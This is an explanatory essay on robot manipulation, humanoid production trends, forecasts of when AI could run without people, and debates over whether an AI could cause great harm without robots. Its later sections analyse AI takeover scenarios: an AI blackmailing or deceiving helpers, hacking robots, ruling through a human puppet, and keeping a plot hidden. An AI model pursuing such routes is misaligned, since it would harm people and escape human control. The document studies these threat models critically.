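Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks products from storage shelves and puts others away, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that the reliability of such robots is above 99% and possibly 99.9%. An arm that picked 10,000 items a day would need help 100 times at 99% and ten times at 99.9%.

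Warehouses are easier for robots than homes are, because the owner can choose the shelves and lighting, keep people out of the way, and give each robot one simple job to repeat all day. Staples Canada removed the conveyors from its largest fulfilment centre to suit robots. Few families would rebuild a kitchen for a machine that loads the dishwasher, or want to retrain it after buying new pans.

Slow robots can still be worthwhile if they work long hours. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's speed does as much as the person does in an eight-hour shift. Most robots that handle objects are slower, working at between a tenth and a third of human speed. A humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels for an hour with about 95% accuracy but at a quarter of a worker's speed, so in 20 hours it would do as much sorting as a worker does in five. Speed matters less at home, where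 a chore like laundry can take all afternoon.

Robots now fold laundry commercially where the items are uniform. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, or roughly 2,200 a day. 99% met the required standard, so about 2,000 did not. In a separate 24-hour test, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention, about one every 100 seconds. Rivière and Denain put this at 60% of human speed, which would mean that a person takes a full minute to fold a napkin. That seems slow, so the comparison may overstate how close the robot is to human speed.

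Giving robots better hands might change factories less than one would expect. Manufacturers have spent decades separating steps that a simple machine can do from those that need human judgement, and on one view few jobs remain where dexterity is the only obstacle to automation. The counterargument is that a versatile robot would help small firms that could never afford a custom assembly line.

### When a demonstration is worth something

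Testing whether a robot's skill transfers resembles the test with unfamiliar alphabets. A robot that folds a shirt on its usual table may have learned to fold shirts in general, or only a sequence of movements that works for that shirt on that table. Only a test with a different shirt and table can show which it learned.

Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key. In the videos, it turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that the company had trained it on those particular locks. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could open others. A robot that can open only one door has little practical value, and a cheap electric lock would do the job better.

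Transfer matters much more in some places than in others because training takes so long. The company collected up to nine hours of demonstrations for most of the tasks in that series. A family would take about two years to spend nine hours on a five-minute weekly chore, so they would need that long to recover the time spent teaching a robot to do it. A warehouse that repeats a movement thousands of times a day would recover the time almost at once. Similarly, a robot that could repair only one model of water pump might suit a water company with thousands of them, but it would be useless to a caretaker with two pumps of another make.

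Laundry and tidying are the most advanced household tasks because robots have shown some ability to do them in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes tidied unfamiliar homes nearly as well as a version trained in those homes. A later model, working in a new home, folded 50 items it had never seen. Other kinds of change, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate, remain largely untested.

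Companies rarely measure transfer, partly because it is expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testing on real robots requires hardware and someone to put everything back after each attempt. Shared testing can spread the cost, but it makes cheating more likely. In RoboArena, a benchmark in which volunteers compare pairs of robot controllers, some teams signed up to judge but often did not finish their assigned comparisons.

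### What humanoid robots are for

Humanoids get more attention than warehouse arms, and sales are growing fast, but nobody knows exactly how many companies have shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) give four estimates for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
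| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | more than 30,000 |

Analysts disagree even about single companies. Counterpoint credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 9,700 robots in that period, while IDC credits it with just over 8,600. Many of these estimates are based on what the makers report.

Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) also breaks shipments down by use. The last column shows how many robots each percentage represents out of 22,000.

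| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data production | more than 60% | more than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Most humanoids perform for audiences, serve as research equipment or are used to record movements for training other robots. About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses, where some are still being tested.

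TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a more industrial breakdown than the previous count, with more than 70% of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses. The two counts may differ less than they appear to, because a robot that a company rents out to dance at a shopping centre could count as either commercial or entertainment.

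Service jobs are growing fastest. Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) describes what the largest makers sell:

- AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories. It expects to have about as many at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.
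- Unitree mostly sells small, cheap humanoids for research, education and entertainment, starting at $4,900.
- UBTech specialises in robots for car and electronics factories, and sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year.
- Galbot says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots, including some in about 200 shops. Its work in pharmacies has moved from pilots to routine operation.

Humanoid robots have so far done their most useful work in places that resemble a warehouse more than a home. A pharmacy is a sensible place to start because medicines come in small, rigid boxes on labelled shelves, so the robot's job is close to warehouse picking. Shipment figures don't show how many hours a robot works or how often someone has to intervene.

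### What holds manipulation back

Roboticists disagree about the main obstacle to handling objects. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, blames the lack of touch. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because videos of hands at work don't record what a hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors sense. People with numb fingertips struggle to strike a match even though they can see it.

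Recent results challenge Brooks's view. The designer of a household challenge for robots included tasks that he thought would require a sense of force, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he says that Physical Intelligence did them using only cameras, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could achieve. But the company's average success rate across the challenge was only about 52%, and its robot took around five times as long as a person to use the key. Cameras may be enough for a robot to do a delicate task sometimes, but it may need touch to succeed 99% of the time. Amazon evidently thought touch was worth adding, since it introduced Vulcan as its first robot with a sense of touch.

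One way to test whether a robot's body or its software is limiting it is to have a person operate it by remote control. If the person can do the task, the robot's hands are good enough for it. Robots usually learn from demonstrations that people record this way, so their hands have already done the tasks they are learning. For those tasks, the remaining problem must be software or data. However, a skilled person may compensate for clumsy hands by going slowly, and the argument doesn't apply to tasks that nobody can do by remote control.

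Control software still has obvious weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) reports on a test in which models estimated the size, speed and acceleration of objects in more than 3,300 videos. The models relied heavily on prior knowledge of the objects, and answered reasonably well even without the video. When the researchers told a model to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked for its width, it failed to scale the width up. The test is from January and newer models are much better at spatial tasks, but it shows that a better camera doesn't help if the model doesn't use the images.

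Rezvani (2026) makes the opposite case in *Why physical AI 2.0 needs a reality check*. He argues that reasoning can't recover what glare or an obstruction hides from the sensors, so robots need richer sensors and software to reconstruct what the sensors missed. He runs a company that builds such software. He is right that reasoning can't replace missing information, though a robot can often get that information by moving its camera. Language models may also help by catching mistakes early, since Anthropic has found that newer ones are better at recognising when a specialised controller's next movement will fail.

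Training data is a serious constraint because nobody has a store of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet. People have to produce the recordings, and the number needed grows quickly with the variety of situations a robot must handle. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations. Training on many tasks first seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained that way with models trained on single tasks, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and the general model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks.

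Batteries, wear and repair limit how long a robot can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge and wheeled ones for 10 to 20, and people have to replace worn parts in all of them. These limits don't explain why robots struggle to insert a cable, because an arm bolted to a bench and running on mains power struggles with it too. They will matter more once robots have the skills for such tasks.

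On this evidence, software and data are the main obstacles for most everyday tasks. Touch probably matters most where parts jam or the hand blocks the view of the work, as when a mechanic slides a coupling onto a shaft.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it.

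Moravec's observation has held up well for manual tasks but badly for mobility, which he included. A mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no robot in Rivière and Denain's review could take out the trash from start to finish. Robots do, however, now drive, fly and swim for paying customers.

That split is a problem for his explanation. Animals swam and walked long before any had hands, so if old skills were the hardest to reproduce, robots should have learned to use their hands first. How much error a task tolerates and how much data exists for it both predict the order better. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, and computers can easily check some of it, but almost nobody has recorded how hard they grip a plate.

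If skill with the hands is hard because evolution took so long to refine it, progress should stay slow however much companies spend. If the main problem is a shortage of data, recordings from the thousands of humanoids now capturing movements should visibly improve that skill within a few years. Brooks would expect little improvement unless the recordings include touch.

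## When could AI systems keep themselves running without people?

If everyone died tomorrow, AI systems would soon shut down because nobody would be left to run the power stations. Ajeya Cotra wants to forecast when that will stop being true. In January 2026, in her AI newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

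Cotra prefers self-sufficiency as a milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which people define so loosely that they can't agree whether it already exists. Self-sufficiency also matters to the fear that AI could kill everyone, because a system that did so before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

### What self-sufficiency requires

With hardware like today's, the AI systems and their robots would have to do at least the following:

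- **Power:** run, maintain and eventually replace power stations and the grid.
- **Mining:** extract raw materials, including quartz pure enough for computer chips.
- **Chip making:** turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light.
- **Construction:** put up data centres and new sources of power.
- **Repair:** fix all of this equipment as it wears out.
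- **Robots:** build and repair the robots that do the other work.

AI systems could multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but after that they would need more chips. Over longer periods they would also have to replace resources that ran out and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

Being able to do the necessary work would not be enough for AI systems to keep themselves running. If they could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI systems might fail soon after the people died. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI systems being able to do such work and actually doing it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

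In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages of automation by what would happen to an industry if its human workers vanished. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines alone could produce something, however slowly. Farming hasn't reached this stage, because despite all its machines it would produce nothing today without people. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise without people. Self-sufficient AI roughly means adequacy across all the industries that make and run AI systems.

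Cotra expects AI research to run without people before the physical industries do. She thinks that today's agents would get stuck within weeks if they did the research alone, but that this will change in the next couple of years. Systems produced by automated research might then learn physical skills from far less data than robots need now. Her forecast for the physical industries depends heavily on this faster learning.

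### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee debated the question in the magazine Asterisk (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

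Lee's view comes largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots from the company Starship deliver lunches around a university campus, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that engineering, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread, since the robots needed no major breakthrough.

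Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, though most are not very useful. Cotra thinks the software that controls them is the main problem. If she is right, a better model could make many existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, particularly their hands and balance.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have performed surgery with remote machines. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. But many of them can use their other hand for the delicate parts of a job, so this is weaker evidence that a robot with two hooks could do the same work.

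Lee's objection about repairs is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Suppose a robot works for m hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes another robot r hours. The share of the robots' working time left for anything else is then 1 − r/m. With a breakdown every 100 hours:

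- Ten-hour repairs leave 90% of the time for other work.
- Fifty-hour repairs leave half.
- Hundred-hour repairs leave none, however many robots there are.

Public evidence on robot breakdowns is scarce. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, listed its shares in November 2026. According to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026), the company's first disclosures show that its newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their high cost limits sales. Future quarterly reports should also cover mechanical problems.

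Lee accepts that robots could make up for clumsy hands by being cheap and reliable. People could redesign machines with bigger knobs, for example. So he thinks robots have to keep working but don't need to match the human body in every respect.

### Knowledge inside the chip plants

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from developing a fault.

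Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, so the systems will already have much of the knowledge. Cotra adds that future systems may be able to recover the rest by reading textbooks and experimenting, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

Lee doubts the profits are as large as they look. Chip plants have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and the remaining workers are there to fix machines. Replacing them would save wages without necessarily producing more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to open new plants. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought know-how might be the hardest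 thing to move.

Cotra's first answer is stronger. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts disappear overnight, whereas Cotra assumes in her forecast that AI systems will have worked beside them for years. Trial and error is a less reliable substitute, because a failed experiment in a chip plant can waste expensive equipment, and the cause of the failure can take a long time to find.

Collier also raised the difficulty that chip making depends on thousands of other products, and companies have less reason to automate an obscure supplier than a TSMC plant. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at these suppliers. Language models learned coding, essay writing and history at about the same time because developers trained them on a very wide range of text, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way.

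### How many people would AI still need?

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of completion. A company can buy a specialised machine that does 95% to 99% of a job, then hire someone to bring it parts, unload it or repair it. That is usually cheaper than buying a humanoid to do everything. Waymo's taxis fit this pattern because they still need occasional remote help.

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone. She also wants to track a weaker measure, the number of people an AI population needs to keep running, and guesses that it is tens of millions today. Checking that guess would require a survey of mines, factories and power stations, which nobody has done.

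These people might not need much training. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people would be needed. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the remaining tasks. Lee thinks the number of people would be far higher, because they also have to log forests, climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. They would also have to be wherever essential supplies come from, such as a mine in Chile.

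Suppose that AI now depends on the full-time work of 50 million people:

| Share of their work done by machines | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 |

Getting down to thousands therefore takes much more than the 99% Lee has in mind. The table also overestimates how easily the remaining work can be combined into full-time jobs. A mine that needs human help for one hour a week still needs someone nearby, and that person can't work the other 39 hours at a chip plant in Taiwan.

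The number of workers it takes to keep AI systems running affects what an AI would need to survive a conflict with people. If it were tens of millions across many countries, those workers would have to keep turning up, and they depend on farms, hospitals and schools. If it were a few thousand, they could be willing defectors or people acting under threat. Cotra therefore thinks a fall to thousands would make an AI takeover much easier to imagine, even though full self-sufficiency might still be years away.

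### Machines more like bacteria

AI might also become self-sufficient without many robots. Cotra suggests that highly intelligent systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence describes bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Microscopic machines that copy themselves could multiply quickly. Starting from one machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, 60 doublings would produce a tonne of them. If each doubling took three hours and the machines never ran short of material or energy, this would take about a week. Nobody knows how to build such a machine that could also do the work of a power station or a chip.

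Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Copying the useful properties of living things might likewise take a different kind of technology and decades of work. He doesn't rule it out. Cotra doesn't claim to know that it would be quick, but argues that it is hard to justify a very low probability that it would be. They disagree about how fast an AI much cleverer than any person could invent things, and there is no trend to extrapolate from.

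### Thirteen doublings

Robots do have a production trend. Lee thinks going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra put current output at about 10,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 100 million a year would take a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings.

Output has already risen well above that. Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 64,000, which leaves 10.6 doublings.

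| Doubling time | Time from 10,000 a year | Time from 64,000 a year | Output reaches 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | late 2031 |
| 12 months | 13.3 years | 10.6 years | early 2037 |
| 24 months | 26.6 years | 21.2 years | late 2047 |

Cotra's ten years end in early 2036. If self-sufficiency required this much output, humanoid production would have to double every ten to eleven months to reach it by then. Lee's median of 50 years would require a doubling time of nearly five years.

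Disagreements about current shipments hardly affect these dates. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry count for the first half of the year that is about twice the lowest estimate for the whole world. That difference is one doubling, so it moves the date by six months in the top row and two years in the bottom row.

Recent growth fits the top row. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, a doubling every 6.3 months. The same report gives a projection of 60,000 for the full year and 500,000 by 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. If growth continued at that slower rate, output would reach 100 million around 2040. Forecasts have been too low before. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, Morgan Stanley expected China to sell around 28,000 humanoids in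 2026. By the end of September, the world total had passed 38,000, nearly all of them probably Chinese.

The number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts as well as on annual output. If output holds steady at 100 million a year, 200 million robots will be in use if each lasts two years, but only 50 million if each lasts six months.

### What could break the trend

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI found that humanoid robot output doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. They distrust the trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Demand from those buyers will run out, so continued growth depends on the robots becoming useful. Output of industrial arms, which have been useful for decades, now doubles only about every eight years. At that rate, humanoid output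 would take about 87 years to reach 100 million a year.

If robots did become useful, the supply of parts would be the next limit on production. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The world's current supply would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. With humanoid production doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in early 2028. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

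Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers, which don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do. Denain and Rivière expect the supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think very strong demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

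They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. In that case, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million is possible only if things go unusually well. Doubling every six months from the present pace would give about 28 million, so the top row of the table is probably too fast.

However, the range Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable requires a doubling only every nine to twelve months, which is about what Cotra's date requires, so the need for factories and gears is no reason to dismiss her forecast. Her forecast depends more on whether robots soon become useful enough for anyone to want millions of them. Denain and Rivière also left out the possibility that robots will help build robots, which would speed up production later.

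### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect AI to direct human workers at first, then robots that build more robots and factories, and eventually molecular-scale machines. They estimate that in the second stage, the robots and factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology.

Binder reached a similar figure from US government accounts for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These input-output tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Companion tables show what equipment each industry owns. One can calculate from both sets of tables how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to make more of itself.

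If machines worth $100 can make a net $70 of new machines a year, and those go straight to work, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in ln(2)/0.7 ≈ 1 year. Today's economy can't grow this fast, because extra factories would have no workers. It also consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that if robots could do all the work, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

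The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity generation. Raw materials would not stop the growth, since mining is only about 1% of output. But an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

The low cost of robot labour would attract the investment. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This assumes the robot works at human speed and never breaks down. It would take 200 days if the robot worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, as Figure's parcel sorter would, and repairs would add to that.

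Binder estimates how fast growth would be once AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. His calculation doesn't estimate when AI might reach that point.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, are much less optimistic about growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so that the ones still done slowly limit everything else. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

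(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Cognitive work is about a third of the US economy. With their preferred value of 0.3 for σ, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes explosive by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Both simulations extend past trends, and they got their history of which tasks people automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

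Binder responds to the weak-links argument that if people are needed for only one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The formula above keeps the number of workers on the remaining tasks fixed, which explains part of the disagreement. How much production can grow depends on whether displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, such as whether an accountant can learn to repair lithography machines.

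But Binder's reply applies only to an economy that still has people. If everyone is dead, nobody does the twentieth task, and output eventually falls to zero if that task is essential. Weak links are therefore a bigger obstacle to self-sufficient AI than to rapid growth.

On the other hand, an AI population could do without many of the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's economy. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten, which an AI population would not need, and rewiring a renovated building, a kind of work it would still need.

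### Do the autumn 2026 results change the forecasts?

Cotra said she would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and progress in general-purpose robotics. If robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also look for machines taking over more of the work at chip plants and power stations.

The technology is still improving. On a benchmark with real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor had two months earlier. Both models faced the same benchmark, so the improvement probably came from the model rather than better arms. This is good evidence for Cotra's view that the AI controlling robots has been holding them back. It gives her only a modest reason to shorten her forecast, since she already expected rapid progress. Williams also expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulations and training data,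 which could speed up work on smaller, faster models.

Lee's signs to watch were the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and particularly their cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, so by his own test he should move somewhat towards Cotra's view. He should not adopt it fully, because his argument was about robots that take over more and more jobs, and most of these robots entertain people or serve as research equipment.

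The autumn's results barely address his worry about repairs. A benchmark of a few hundred attempts shows whether a model can unfold a T-shirt, but not whether the arm will still work after a year. Language models can also control fixed arms and other specialised machines, so better control could just as easily lead to the future Lee expects, in which a machine does 99% of a job and a person does the rest.

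The results therefore give Lee more reason than Cotra to change his mind, mostly about how soon robots will have the necessary skills. To settle more of the disagreement, someone would have to publish how often working humanoids break down and how many people it takes to keep them running.

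## Can an AI system cause great physical harm without robots?

An AI system might need very little physical infrastructure to hurt people, although it would need power stations, mines and chip plants to survive without them. Crime bosses have run their gangs from prison because other people did the physical work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a capable AI system could direct people from a computer in much the same way.

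The evidence is easy to misread because it covers both the danger that a person uses AI as a tool in an attack and the danger that an AI system pursues harm nobody asked for. Evidence that AI could help to kill many people is not evidence that it could cause human extinction, because an attack that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million alive.

### The argument from Yudkowsky and Soares

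The argument on If Anyone Builds It comes down to five premises:

1. An AI system that can talk to users or reach the internet can affect the world beyond its servers.
2. Some people will do what it wants if it pays, blackmails, tricks or simply asks them.
3. Online, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do.
4. It can take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, and companies may put AI in charge of fleets of robots anyway.
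5. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any person, may not need robots at all. A couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that lacking a body would not hold a superintelligent AI back for long, and that people who disagree have failed to imagine how resourceful it would be.

The first three premises already hold on a small scale. Agents can hire people, and Luna has staffed a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model had never tried to build a following. Another language model, also without trying, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. But going to a parade takes an evening at most. These cases show that AI can get people to do things that are easy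 and seem harmless, which is weak evidence that it could get them to do something dangerous.

The premise about robots becomes more plausible as companies deploy more of them. The premise about the biology laboratory matters most for extinction, and it has no precedent. It is a prediction about what a mind much better than any human mind could design, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it plausible but not certain.

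Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a related argument that depends less on genius. On his blog, Cold Takes, he imagines a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as Earth's, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them and, for the same reason, about a large number of AI systems without bodies.

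### People run the machines

Timothy B. Lee replies in Understanding AI that intelligence is not enough to control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and the people who do that work can stop doing it.

Lee therefore wants people to stay firmly in control of the physical world, an approach he calls physicalism. It would mean protecting power plants and factories from hackers, and being cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones.

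In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee considers Karnofsky's argument and asks how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. A deserted island would need a port and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops scattered around the world could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

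Some readers objected that an AI would not have to recruit anyone, because it could take over systems that people already obey. Amazon warehouse workers follow a computer's instructions about what to pack, and millions of drivers follow the route on their phones. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, but he says they shouldn't put it in charge. That makes his argument partly a recommendation. The argument is less reassuring if companies don't follow that recommendation, and warehouse robots and driverless taxis are already spreading.

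Lee also doubts that an AI could talk people into helping it. He points out in Understanding AI that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI starts with no friends. This objection has weakened, since models have changed political opinions through text alone in large experiments, and GPT-4o's users evidently became attached to it. But changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting them to commit a serious crime.

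### How many people would have to keep quiet?

Lee's army and Yudkowsky and Soares's laboratory differ most in the number of helpers they need. If each helper has an independent chance q of exposing the plan, the chance that none of n helpers does so is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%:

| Helpers | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Lee could therefore be right that a robot army would almost certainly be discovered, and Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right that two assistants would not be.

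Helpers often know too little to give the plan away, though the formula assumes they know enough. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This is a serious problem for Lee's claim that workers would get suspicious. But Biopreparat had a government behind it, so it was not at risk of a local official turning down its permits.

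### Turchin's middle position

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, describes a scenario in which an AI system controls a government. He first explains why Yudkowsky's scenario relies on nanotechnology, here meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. These machines could spread unnoticed, strike everywhere at once and keep working without people. An AI that built ordinary robots instead could be attacked before it finished, and people could cut its power if it still depended on their grid.

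Many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are unlikely, so Turchin asks whether AI could kill everyone without either. In his scenario, an AI takes power in one country with human help and rules through a human puppet. It then builds a robot industry there that can run without people. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with several kinds of weapon at once.

Turchin mainly argues that an AI would need robotic infrastructure to survive without humans. He accepts that an AI without robots could rule over people or kill everyone, but killing everyone would end the AI too. His title is therefore slightly stronger than his argument, because an AI that was not trying to survive could kill everyone without building that infrastructure.

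That step is also the least believable. Turchin guesses that it might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. He says the robotic industry would have to grow until it was comparable in size to the world economy, and concedes that hiding it could be difficult. Even Binder, who is optimistic about robots, expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

### Intelligence or logistics?

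Some of these disagreements are about what a very intelligent system could think of or talk people into, and others are about materials, labour and time.

| Question | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| Could an AI persuade strangers to do dangerous things? | Intelligence |
| Could it invent self-copying machines with help from a small laboratory? | Intelligence |
| Could it replace most physical tests with careful thought? | Intelligence |
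| Could it build an army or a robotic industry before anyone stopped it? | Logistics |
| Could it keep its computers running after people were gone? | Logistics |

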